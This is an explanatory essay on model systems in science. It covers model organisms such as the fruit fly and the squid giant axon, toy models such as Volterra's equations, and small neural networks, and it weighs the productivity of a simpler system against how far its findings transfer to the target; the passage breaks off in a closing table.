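# Model systems in science and the conditions that justify studying a simpler system in place of a complicated one

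## What a model system is

A model system is one that scientists study, at least partly, to learn about a more complicated system. Biologists study flies, worms and mice to learn about animals in general or about people. Economists study small imaginary economies, and computer scientists train networks that fit on a laptop to learn about networks that need a data centre. The practice dates back at least to the late 1600s, when Marcello Malpighi examined the lungs of frogs because they were much simpler than those of mammals but had a comparable basic structure, as Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) recount in *What's so special about model organisms?* How good such a choice is depends on how readily the simple system yields findings (its productivity) and how far those findings hold in the complicated one (their transferability). Both conditions presuppose some agreement on what a model system is,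 but philosophers of biology agree on this less than one might expect.

The standard example of a model system is the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students at Columbia University bred in the early twentieth century to find out how heredity works. Because the fly is small and its generations are short, they could keep large populations and observe many generations. They found that certain traits tend to be inherited together and used this pattern to map the positions of genes on chromosomes. This work gave early support to the theory that chromosomes carry heredity. Levy and Currie write in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that Morgan's group treated these results as applying to moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants, apparently without ever stating in detail how widely they held.

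The next example comes from computing and requires some definitions. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In training by gradient descent, a computer calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters or more, trained on a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Current chat assistants are built on such models.

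Suppose a researcher wants to know why a large language model acquires some ability abruptly, late in its training. She can't afford to train one a hundred times with small variations, so she trains a network of a few thousand parameters on an artificial task such as sparse parity. In this task, the network must tell whether the number of 1s in a small, hidden subset of the input bits is even or odd. She can repeat the training as often as she likes and inspect every parameter at every step.

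The fly and the small network are model systems. The target is the complicated system that the researcher wants to understand. Morgan's target was sexually reproducing organisms in general, and hers is the large language model. Extrapolation is the inference from a finding in the model system to a claim about the target. A sound finding may not extrapolate. Morgan's maps are correct for flies but don't describe a cat's chromosomes, while the more general claim that genes sit in a fixed order along chromosomes holds for both. Biologists sometimes use the term "model system" more narrowly. The Scientist's *Science without laws* defines it as an organism, object or process that researchers select for intensive study as an exemplar of some widespread feature of life or disease, which excludes systems that stand in for one particular target.

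### Theories, samples, simulations and benchmarks

A theory, such as the chromosome theory of heredity, is a body of claims. *When scientists play* (Hangleiter, 2014) describes the aim of a theory as unifying as many phenomena as possible under as few principles as possible. A model system, such as the fly, has behaviour of its own. Morgan's students could breed flies, watch them and be surprised by what they did.

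A model system differs from a sample, a simulation and a benchmark. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters has a sample, which belongs to the electorate she wants to know about and is no simpler than the rest of it. A simulation is a computation of how a system behaves under stated rules. To forecast tomorrow's weather, for example, meteorologists run a simulation with as much detail about the real atmosphere as the computer can handle. Simulation is a way of studying something, and researchers often use it to study a model system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Computer-vision researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to rank their programs. The same photographs could serve in a model system if somebody trained a small network on them to learn how larger networks come to recognise objects.

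Some cases are hard to classify. The colossal squid lives in the deep sea, and nobody has a live one to measure. The biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid of the same family and concluded that it needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, which suggests that it floats and waits for prey. Levy and Currie treat the small squid as a sample of their family and point out that the inference has the same form as Morgan's. The small squid do stand in for an animal that nobody can measure directly, but they are easier to catch without being much simpler, so under the definition used here they narrowly count as a sample rather than a model system.

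### Found, built and written down

Model systems also differ in where they come from. Morgan's students collected their first flies from window sills and back yards, but within a few years they were rearing nearly all of them in the laboratory. The Wistar Institute standardised its rats in 1906, and the lower variability made results easier to reproduce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) describes such a standardised organism as both a sample of nature and a human artefact, and notes the paradox that biologists call their standard laboratory strain the "wild type". A highly standardised animal can resemble its targets less, which is why some biomedical researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again.

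Other model systems are built. A biologist grows human cells in a dish, and a computer scientist chooses a network's size, training data and task. In the Phillips-Newlyn machine of the 1950s, economists pumped water through pipes and tanks to show how money flows between the sectors of an economy.

Most economic models, though, exist only on paper, as a set of assumptions about households, firms and prices from which the economist derives consequences. The best-studied model of this written-down kind comes from ecology. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic all but ceased, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona noticed that predatory fish made up a larger share of the population afterwards than before. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, wrote down two equations for the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P):

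dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when nothing eats them, a the rate at which predators catch them, b the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators, and m the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall out of step, around average values of m/(ab) for prey and r/a for predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate f lowers r to r − f and raises m to m + f, so the average number of prey rises and the average number of predators falls. When fishing stops, the shift reverses, as D'Ancona had seen. Real fish do not mix at random or hunt a single prey species, as Volterra assumed, but he argued that the model kept the feature that mattered, which was that predators reduce the number of prey and are themselves more numerous when prey are plentiful.

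This is a toy model, a model system that is deliberately very simple. Hangleiter adds that scientists use toy models to gain qualitative knowledge and do not expect numerical predictions from them.

Volterra's equations were a theoretical model, and he knew everything that had gone into them because he wrote them. Parkkinen (2017), in *Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?*, argues that a theoretical model lets a scientist work out what follows from existing knowledge and assumptions about the target, whereas an animal experiment needs a further, inductive step from animal to target. A small neural network does not fit either category well. Its maker wrote the code and can read every parameter, but does not know beforehand what procedure training will produce, and has to investigate the result much as Morgan investigated flies.

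The material a system is made of also doesn't determine how it functions as a model. Ratcliff and colleagues selected yeast for larger size until it formed clumps of many cells, and argued that they had watched multicellularity evolve. Levy and Currie class this as theoretical modelling using living things, because the yeast served as an analogue of ancient evolution and the experimenters made no claims specific to yeast or its relatives.

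### Representation, specimen or carrier

Philosophers disagree about what a model organism is, and each definition requires a different kind of evidence before researchers can apply a finding about flies to anything else.

Ankeny and Leonelli hold that a model organism represents other organisms, and they distinguish its representational scope from its representational target. The scope is the range of organisms onto which researchers can project their results, and the target is the phenomenon they use the organism to explore. If a physiologist studies frogs to understand breathing in mammals, the scope is mammals and the target is respiration. (Their "target" is a phenomenon, whereas "target" as defined above means the complicated system itself.) Any experimental animal has some scope and some target, but in their view the fly, the mouse or the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* qualifies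 as a "model organism" because its scope and target are both wide. Biologists use it to study genetics, development and physiology together, and they expect the results to apply far beyond its own kind.

On this account, such an organism is a good representation if it is plausible. Ankeny and Leonelli define plausibility as the degree to which researchers judge that using the organism is acceptable to their peers and fits existing knowledge, questions and methods. They concede that an organism can be plausible before much evidence exists. Early worm researchers, for example, found the case for *C. elegans* compelling while they still knew little about how far its genes matched those of other animals. Plausibility therefore explains why a community adopts an organism, but not whether a given result is true of people. In *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, Sartori (2023) also defends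 the representational view and partly fills this gap with the idea of a key, a rule that translates a feature of the model into a feature of the target, as a map's scale turns centimetres into kilometres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, only "local" keys, which link specific properties of the model and the target, can support a claim to accuracy. Each finding then needs its own justification, even in an organism with a good overall record, such as the fly.

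Levy and Currie think this likens organisms too closely to equations. Volterra could list the features his model shared with a fishery, but Morgan could not list what flies share with cats. He did not need to, because he was treating the fly as a specimen of a wider class. Levy and Currie describe two kinds of evidence that a specimen is representative. The first is circumstantial. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the squid's giant nerve fibre to work out how a nerve impulse arises, as the membrane becomes permeable to sodium and then to potassium. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of these substances had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the mechanism might be the same elsewhere. The second kind of evidence is common ancestry. Related species tend to keep their common ancestor's features, especially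 the more basic ones.

Ankeny and Leonelli accept that ancestry is essential to this research but argue that other factors matter too. Biologists often chose their organisms without knowing precisely where they sat on the evolutionary tree, and many of the classic ones turned out to be outliers. This objection applies more to how scientists came to trust the fly and the worm than to Levy and Currie's claim about what would justify that trust. A more serious restriction, which Levy and Currie state themselves, is that the argument from ancestry works only in biology. Economists have no equivalent. A small neural network and a large language model may share a design and training method, but researchers would have to show that this supports inferences from one to the other as common ancestry does.

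Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, try to reconcile the two camps. They argue that an organism is the carrier of a model, and that the model consists only of the part that scientists have selected and interpreted. In the Phillips-Newlyn machine, the flow of water represents money, but the pump that keeps it moving represents nothing. Their biological example is the ABC model of flower development, which came from genetic work on thale cress and snapdragon. It posits three gene activities, called A, B and C. A alone produces sepals, A and B together produce petals, B and C together produce stamens, and C alone produces carpels. Almost everything else about the plants is left out of the model. The selected part has to resemble its counterpart in the target, but a mouse need not resemble a patient in general. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how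 inferences from the model to the target are justified. They agree in principle with Sartori and think ancestry matters when scientists choose an organism.

A review in the *BJPS Review of Books* called the scheme in Rachel A. Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) coherent but largely decoupled from the concerns of practising scientists. But the differences between accounts matter in practice when someone has to defend a particular result. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers identified the key genes that regulate programmed cell death, the orderly process by which an organism disposes of some of its own cells. Before anyone had looked in humans, Levy and Currie would have justified the extrapolation by common descent and by how basic the process is. Sartori would have asked for a rule that pairs the worm's genes with parts that do the same job in human cells. Prieto and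 Fábregas-Tejeda would have compared the two processes and ignored the difference in body plan. Biologists later found corresponding genes in humans. By Levy and Currie's standard, looking directly in humans is no longer extrapolation, and the worm serves instead as a guide to what to look for.

### Exemplars and surrogates

How much similarity a scientist needs also depends on what she uses the model system for. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (Bolker 2009) distinguishes two uses. Scientists study an exemplar to learn about a wider class that it belongs to, as developmental biologists study the zebrafish to learn about vertebrate embryos. They study a surrogate in place of one particular target that is inaccessible or hard to study, as when they use a mouse in place of a patient. Exemplars mostly serve basic research and surrogates mostly serve medicine, though one species can be used in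 both ways, and Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often are.

An exemplar has to be typical of its class, and choosing one for convenience makes this less likely. Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff complained in 1997 that species which are easy to experiment on tend to lack common biological features such as complex life cycles. A surrogate can be atypical in most respects, provided that it responds to the treatment under study as its target would. Morgan's fly was an exemplar, but the small network could be either. A researcher who uses it as an example of how networks learn by gradient descent has to show that it is typical of such networks. A researcher who uses it as a stand-in for a particular chat assistant has to show that the two respond alike to the same change in training.

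## The argument for studying a simpler system

The case for any model system, exemplar or surrogate, rests on two conditions. Productivity is how much researchers can learn from a system for a given amount of time, money and effort. If a year of work on flies yields twenty findings and a year of work on people yields one, flies are twenty times as productive. Transferability is how much of what researchers learn from the model system also holds in the target. If five of the twenty fly findings also hold in people, their transferability is 25%. Transferability depends on the kind of finding as well as on the two systems, which is why Morgan's general claim about gene order held for cats but his maps did not.

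Edelman (2024), in *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, defends a style of research on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) that relies on both conditions, though the two terms are not his. He trains networks on simple tasks with exact mathematical definitions, such as sparse parity and modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock). He holds that this training can produce rich and unexpected results even though the data are simple, which is a claim about productivity. He also holds that understanding these results helps explain puzzles about current networks, which is a claim about transferability.

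### Two extremes

Neither condition is enough on its own. If findings only had to transfer to the target, the best model system would be the target itself or an exact copy. Jorge Luis Borges's short parable "On Exactitude in Science" describes a map so detailed that it was as large as the kingdom it showed and had no practical use.

The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on neuroscience, applies the parable to Centaur, a language model that researchers used to simulate how people behave in simple psychological experiments, such as pressing a button for one colour and not for another. Centaur has more than 70 billion parameters. Measured by connections between neurons, it is about 1,000 times larger than a fruit fly's nervous system and 10 million times larger than a roundworm's, although according to the essay this probably overstates the gap, because biological circuits have other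 adjustable features. Flies and worms also make decisions and learn from rewards, and artificial networks of one to four neurons can solve many of the experimental tasks. Researchers can observe and alter every connection in Centaur, but nobody knows independently how it works, so they can hardly tell whether their tools are giving the right answer, whereas they can tell in a network of three neurons.

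Noughts and crosses lies at the other extreme. A child can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon, and a computer can list every possible game. But it is useless as a model of how a general plans a campaign, because it has no chance events, hidden information or supply lines. Chess, which early researchers in artificial intelligence took as a model of thinking, is harder to judge. The amount a researcher learns about the target is roughly the number of findings multiplied by the share that transfer, so the researcher learns little if either is close to zero.

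### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The target matters.
2. Direct study of the target is slow, costly or forbidden.
3. The simpler system is productive.
4. Enough of what researchers find in the simpler system transfers to the target.
5. Therefore, researchers will learn more about the target if they spend some of their effort on the simpler system.

A sceptic might agree that the target matters but doubt that anyone is still studying it. According to The Transmitter, most neuroscientists want to know how neural circuits generate behaviour such as a cat's creep or an octopus's undulations, but many of them work on tasks in which an animal pulls one of two levers. A laboratory that has spent twenty years on the lever task may come to treat the task as the thing to explain. A simple system sometimes deserves study for its own sake, but a defender who gives this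 reply can no longer justify the work on levers by the importance of natural behaviour.

Ecology is the clearest example of why direct study is difficult. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, quotes the ecologist Stuart Pimm, who wrote in 1991 that the phenomena of interest occur over decades to centuries and across large areas. A ten-year study counted as long-term and required at least four consecutive grants from the US National Science Foundation, and experiments rarely covered more than a few hectares. One might object that these obstacles are temporary because instruments and computers keep improving.

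In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins objected to a "brute force" approach that would represent a biological community one-to-one, with perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters. He argued that some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, that the equations exceeded the capacity of even good computers, and that any solution would be a tangle of sums and products with no meaning for a human reader. Faster computers have weakened his objection about capacity, but they don't make the solution any easier to understand, and Centaur has the same problem.

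Experience supports the premise about productivity by suggesting that researchers can get more out of a system simple enough to understand than they put in. The Ising model, for example, is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. It can be stated in a few lines, but SciLogs' *Toy model story* notes that an exact description of its phase transition, the abrupt change between an ordered and a disordered state, takes dozens of pages of mathematics.

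The premise about transfer is the hardest to defend, but some uses of a simple system barely depend on it. Neuroscientists often silence one neuron at a time to learn what each contributes. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers tried this on an artificial network with a single hidden neuron and showed that silencing single neurons or connections gives a wrong picture of how the network works. They proposed silencing combinations instead, and later applied that method to a model with 56 billion parameters. One failure, even on the simplest network, is enough to show that a method is not reliable in general. Success on such a network is much weaker evidence of reliability, because the method may still fail on a network with a billion neurons.

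Even if all four premises hold, they justify devoting only some of the research effort to simpler systems. If every researcher reasons the same way, a whole field can end up studying the same few systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the US government's 1990 report on the Human Genome Project featured a limited set of organisms, including one bacterium, yeast, the fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. Each may have been a sensible choice, but a biological process missing from all of them would have gone unnoticed.

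### Lewontin's complaint

The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin thought that simplification often removes what made the target worth studying. The Los Angeles Times' *For Complex Concepts, a Model of Simplicity* reports his complaint about simplified models of human behaviour that drew on data from fruit flies. Scientists choose a simple organism because it is easier to study, he said, "but you factor out everything that's interesting in the process."

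Physicists have a standard reply, which is that one discards the difficult parts of a problem, masters the rest and then returns to what one left out. Einstein arrived at special relativity by imagining a universe without gravity, and years later he worked out how to put gravity back, which gave him general relativity. The physicist Kip Thorne, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, regards such extreme idealisations as central to progress in physics. But this defence depends on later restoring what was left out, and nobody knows how to restore language and upbringing when the simpler system is a fly.

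Levins, Lewontin's coauthor, gives a better reply, which is that whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question. The founders of population genetics, J. B. S. Haldane, R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, assumed a constant environment, although they knew that real environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. If the advantage of a gene varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect falls between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would have complicated the mathematics without changing the answer. A biologist who asks how organisms adapt to changing environments can't make the same assumption, because it removes the environmental change she wants to study.

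On this view, Lewontin was right about some questions and wrong about others. A fly has enough in common with people to be informative about how nervous systems learn from rewards, but it has none of the features a historian would use to explain why people riot.

It is also hard to know in advance which features can be left out. Deep linear networks are neural networks without the non-linear steps between layers. They can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have, so they lack what makes ordinary networks powerful. Theorists can solve their training exactly, and find that the networks learn the simpler components of a task before the complex ones. Imbue (2026), a company that supports this research and so has an interest in its success, reports the same pattern in realistic networks.

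Levins proposed a way to detect when a result comes from a model's simplifications. He suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and trusting the results that all of them produce. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. One of his examples was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He derived it from three models, one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with explicit genetics.

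His example of a fragile result begins with the standard equation for a population x that grows towards a ceiling K at a rate r:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

This equation implies that populations with a high r are smaller on average. But a high r also makes a population crash faster whenever it exceeds K, which nobody intended when they defined r as a rate of increase. Adding a term −px for animals lost to outside predators can reverse the result. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Agreement among models guards against such accidents, but not against a false assumption that all the models share.

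### Generality, realism and precision

Levins is better known for arguing that a manageable model can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few quantities that govern a particular stock in the short term and compute exact predictions for it. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism and use general equations such as Volterra's, hoping that the errors will cancel. Levins himself preferred to give up precision. His models specified only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, and yielded predictions such as "more in the tropics than in temperate regions".

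Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that he had defined none of the three terms. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes the definitions they supplied. A model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it accounts for more independent variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it makes point predictions. On these definitions, the sacrifice is sometimes unnecessary. A model of population growth that ignores crowding is a special case of a model that includes it, with the crowding effect set to zero, so the fuller model is more realistic and no less general.

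Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that generality, realism and precision could increase together, since a poor model can improve in every respect at once. He had denied that all three could reach their maximum together, because near the limit of what is possible, a gain in one requires a loss in another. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always improved it in every way. He also rejected defining realism by the number of variables. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic enough, while a model that includes only zinc and magnesium has more variables but is less realistic, because it leaves out nitrogen and phosphorus.

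Orzack and Sober were right that no logical law forces the trade-off, but Levins was probably right that modellers face it in practice. *A strategy to what end?* interprets his claim to be that a model that maximised generality, realism and precision would be too unwieldy to use. This interpretation fits his 1966 wording better than his 1993 reply. It also connects the trade-off to productivity, since a fuller model may resemble its target more closely and still teach less because nobody can work with it.

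An unrealistic model can even be useful because its result fails to hold. Plutynski gives the example of Motoo Kimura's 1968 calculation for neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm their carriers. A population of N organisms with two copies of each gene has 2N copies. If neutral mutations arise at a rate u per copy, 2Nu new ones appear in each generation. Each has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to the whole population, so the rate at which they replace older variants is

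2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

and the size of the population drops out. Hardly any real gene meets these assumptions exactly. Biologists use the calculation as a baseline, and where the data depart from it, they suspect natural selection. John McDonald and Martin Kreitman did this in 1991 with a gene in related species of *Drosophila*. They counted the mutations that change a protein and those that don't. Neutral evolution predicts the same ratio between species as within them, but they found too many protein-changing differences between species and concluded that selection had favoured them.

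Rice describes a trade-off that is more like the one between productivity and transferability. Modellers want to compare their models with experiments they can perform and want the models to apply in many settings, but achieving one tends to make the other harder. Kenneth Wilson ran eight experiments on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds, to find out how many eggs it should lay when the larvae compete for food. He could test rival models in detail, but only for one population of one species. Fisher's theory of natural selection applies to any evolving population, but Fisher acknowledged that biologists would always lack the data to calculate the genetic changes taking place in a real population.

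Rice calls this a tendency with exceptions. In some materials, physicists can measure properties at an intermediate scale that are stable and hardly depend on microscopic details, so one model is both easy to test and widely applicable. His notion of applicability is looser than transferability, because scientists can usefully apply a model, such as the ideal gas law, to a system whose causes it misdescribes. But his exceptions suggest that researchers do not always have to accept narrow findings in order to study a productive system.

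### How many findings have to transfer

An invented example shows how productivity and transferability combine. Suppose a researcher has two years. If she studies the target directly, she makes one finding a year and ends with two. If she instead spends the first year on a model system, she gets 20 candidate findings, and she spends the second year checking them all in the target. If 10% of them hold, she again ends with two. If more than 10% hold, the model system is the better choice, even though most of the candidates may be false of the target.

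The result depends heavily on the cost of checking. In the example, a check takes a twentieth of a year, while a finding made directly in the target takes a whole year. This is plausible where most of the work lies in knowing what to look for, as when biologists looked for human counterparts of the worm's cell-death genes. Let g be the time needed to produce one candidate, c the time needed to check it, and d the time needed for one direct finding. The model system breaks even when the share of candidates that transfer is

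t = (g + c)/d

With g at 0.05 years and d at one year, the figures for a two-year project are as follows.

| Time to check one candidate | Candidates produced and checked | Share that must transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 years | 20 | 10% |
| 0.2 years | 8 | 25% |
| 0.45 years | 4 | 50% |
| 0.95 years | 2 | 100% |

These figures assume that she divides her time sensibly. With checks at 0.2 years each, she should stop after eight candidates and spend the remaining 1.6 years checking them. If she still gave a full year to the model system, she would have 20 candidates but time to check only five, and 40% would have to transfer. The calculation also assumes that all findings are equally valuable and that she can't tell beforehand which are likely to transfer. If she can tell, she should check those first, and a smaller share of the model system's findings would have to transfer.

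A more productive model system helps only up to a point. When a check takes 0.45 years, even a system that produced candidates instantly would need 45% of them to transfer. If she skipped the checks, two years on the model system would give her 40 candidates, but at a transfer rate of 10% only four would be true of the target, and she couldn't tell which. Where checking in the target is impossible or forbidden, she needs some other reason to expect a particular finding to carry over, such as common ancestry or a shared mechanism.

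## Productivity, or how much a system lets us learn

In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote that for a large number of problems there is "some animal of choice, or a few such animals" that researchers can study most conveniently. His example was a tortoise whose windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to measure each lung's gas exchange separately, as his teacher, Christian Bohr, wanted to do. Krogh's own experiments on tortoises and frogs helped him show that gas passes through the lungs by diffusion alone, and physiologists later extended this result to mammals, as Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues recount in *How to choose your research organism*. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had made a similar point in 1865, writing that a lucky choice of animal, instrument or chemical reagent is often enough to settle a very general question.

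Biologists call this idea Krogh's principle. But "conveniently" covers several different advantages, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### The parts of productivity

First, the phenomenon has to occur in the system. Mice don't develop Alzheimer's disease unless researchers insert particular human genes, so they can't use ordinary mice to study how the disease begins. Researchers also have to be able to observe the phenomenon. Some eggs have opaque shells, so embryologists who want to watch cells divide look for species with clearer ones. Finally, researchers need to be able to change one factor at a time to tell which change produced an effect.

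Whether a system meets these requirements depends on the question. Biologists have learned a great deal about development from the worm *C. elegans*, but the physiologist Kevin Strange wrote in 2002 that it "violates Krogh's Principle" for electrical recording. Most of its cells are very small, and a tough, pressurised skin keeps electrodes out.

Trials should also be cheap and fast. In 2019 the University of Michigan charged its researchers $0.44 a day to house a mouse and $17.42 to house a pig. American embryologists long relied on the frog *Rana pipiens*, which they couldn't breed in captivity or keep healthy for more than a few months. The African frog *Xenopus*, by contrast, resists disease and breeds all year.

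Researchers can learn more from a system if they have an independent way to check their conclusions about it. A geneticist who infers from some crosses that two genes lie close together, for example, can test this by predicting the result of a different cross and counting the offspring. The system should also still be able to produce results that researchers don't expect.

Lastly, tools and past results accumulate. Dietrich and colleagues quote the biologist Stefania Castagnetti, who works on species that few others study. For each new species, she has to find out when it reproduces, how to obtain mature eggs and even how to mount an embryo for filming, all of which a fly geneticist can look up.

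If a system lacks the phenomenon we want to study, its productivity for that question is zero, no matter how cheap the trials are or how many tools exist.

### The squid's giant axon

An axon is the long fibre along which a nerve cell sends its impulses. The giant axon of the squid *Loligo* is 0.5 to 0.8 mm wide, according to the teaching site *Interactive Computational Neuroscience*, while the thickest axons in mammals are about 0.02 mm wide. The squid's axon is wide enough for an experimenter to slide a wire into it lengthwise.

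Hodgkin and Huxley first recorded from inside a squid giant axon in 1939. The inside of an axon at rest is electrically negative relative to the outside, and they were surprised to find that it briefly becomes positive during an impulse. The accepted theory implied that an impulse only cancels the difference.

The nerve impulse was hard to explain because the voltage across the axon's membrane and the current through it affect each other. The voltage controls how easily ions (charged atoms) cross the membrane, and the current they carry changes the voltage. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon*, broke this loop with the voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the voltage at a chosen level by supplying as much current as crosses the membrane. The size of that current shows how easily ions cross at that voltage.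 A wire inside the axon keeps the voltage the same along its length, so no impulse travels down it and disturbs the measurement.

When Hodgkin and Huxley made the inside of the axon less negative, a brief current flowed inward, followed by a longer-lasting current outward. In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane* (1952), they set out to identify the ions responsible by changing only the sodium concentration outside the axon. They diluted the surrounding sea water with a solution that contained choline in place of sodium. The inward current then disappeared, while the outward current remained. They concluded that sodium carries the inward current and potassium the outward one, and by comparing the records they could work out how each current changes over time.

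Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, combined the measurements in an equation for the current I through each square centimetre of membrane. In modern notation it reads:

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴(V − EK) + gNa m³h(V − ENa) + gL(V − EL)

V is the voltage across the membrane. The membrane stores charge, and C dV/dt is the current that changes the amount stored. The next term is the potassium current. EK is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to cross, so V − EK measures how strongly it is driven in or out. gK is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, and n⁴ is the fraction of that maximum reached at a given moment. The sodium term has the same form, with m³h as the fraction. The last term is a small leak of other ions, with constant conductance.

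The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and each follows an equation of the same type. For n it is

dn/dt = αn(1 − n) − βn n

where the rates αn and βn depend on the voltage. If the inside becomes less negative, m rises quickly, while n rises and h falls more slowly. This difference in speed produces the impulse. A small disturbance raises m, and sodium flows in and makes the inside less negative still, which raises m further. By the time the inside has become positive, h has fallen far enough to shut off the sodium current and n has risen far enough to let potassium out, and the inside turns negative again. The fourth power accounts for the slow start of the potassium current. When n doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the potassium conductance rises sixteenfold, so little happens until n is fairly large.

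Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers and rates in their equations to fit their voltage-clamp records, so agreement with those records proved little. But they could check the equations against the speed of an impulse travelling along the axon, which they had not fitted. They calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2, an error of about 11%.

The form of the equations worked well in other tissues. CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952* notes that almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue use it, including models of heart muscle. Physiologists had to fit the numbers again for each tissue, and sometimes they had to change the terms as well. In 1964, Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Huxley replaced m³ with m² for frog nerve. In rabbits, the gaps in the fibre's insulating sheath, where the impulse arises, have almost no potassium current, and the voltage recovers mainly through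 the leak. The original equations are not entirely right even for the squid. They predict that a steady current will trigger a train of impulses, but the real axon usually fires once. John Clay and colleagues published a modification in 2008 to correct this.

### How the fruit fly became more productive

Most of the squid's advantage as a model system was natural to the animal. Philosophers call such species Krogh organisms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers tend not to standardise them or build lasting institutions around them. The fruit fly naturally breeds quickly, but Morgan's group and its successors created much of the fly's productivity.

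Geneticists value the fly partly because its inherited variations are easy to see and sort. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this can't explain why anyone first chose the fly, since it became an advantage only after Morgan's laboratory had found the variants. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), the historian Robert Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it burns. Each mutant that Morgan's students found served as a marker for mapping others, and the mapping crosses turned up more mutants.

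The group also settled practical details, such as the size of the bottles, the recipe for the food and the material of the stoppers. As more laboratories took up the fly, a newsletter called the *Drosophila Information Service* circulated this knowledge, including instructions for building a constant-temperature chamber. A newcomer could then start on a research question without first learning by trial and error how to keep flies alive.

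Accumulated tools can also keep researchers with an organism after a better one has become available. Suppose that each finding in an established organism takes 0.1 years of work. A new organism would need three years of preparation, after which each finding would take only 0.05 years. For N findings the two cost the same when

0.1N = 3 + 0.05N

which gives N = 60. A researcher who hopes to make 20 findings should stay with the established organism. But a community that expects to make 200 would need 13 years of work with the new organism and 20 with the old one. If nobody can organise or pay for the preparation, the whole field may stay where it is, even though each member has chosen sensibly. The biologist Warren Burggren observed in 1999 that some animal models become so popular that researchers stop exploring more compelling ones.

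### Controlled but not fully known

Researchers may have less left to learn from a system once they know it well. The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger explains how a well-controlled system can still produce something new. In his account, an experimental system consists of "technical objects", which are the well-understood, often standardised parts that keep conditions stable, and an "epistemic thing", which is the part under investigation that nobody yet fully understands. The technical objects have to limit what the epistemic thing can do, or the results would be impossible to interpret. But if they fixed every outcome, the experiment would only demonstrate what the researchers already knew.

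For Hodgkin and Huxley, the wire, the feedback circuit and the sea water were technical objects, and the membrane was the epistemic thing. Later physiologists routinely used the voltage clamp as a technical object to investigate other cells. One animal can be both a technical object and an epistemic thing. Mouse researchers standardise a strain's genes, cages and care so that laboratories can repeat each other's work, and they do this to find out something about the mouse that they can't predict.

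Investigators who want a definite answer usually choose a familiar organism, but those looking for new questions may do better with an unfamiliar one. Some biologists call the second strategy the inverse Krogh principle. Their example is the red kangaroo, which led researchers to new questions about how animals move.

### What biologists look for

Dietrich and colleagues compiled twenty criteria that biologists use to choose an organism. They started from more than 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle and added interviews, laboratory observations and historical research. They acknowledge that many published accounts justify a choice in retrospect, so the list may reflect the reasons biologists consider respectable more than their actual reasons.

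Ankeny and Leonelli's idea of a "repertoire" is broader. It covers the material and social conditions that turn a short-term collaboration into a stable research community, from the organism's life cycle to funding and leadership. Their list for model organisms has 31 items. The table sorts both lists by the condition each item mainly serves.

| Mainly serves | Twenty criteria | Repertoire |
|---|---|---|
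| Productivity | 14: ease of supply, ethical considerations, standardisation, viability and durability, responsiveness, available methods, risks to researchers, previous use, training requirements, informational resources, institutional support, cost, community support, novelty | 26, including a short life cycle, easy breeding, genetic tools, databases, stock centres, free exchange of materials, charismatic leaders and long-term government funding |
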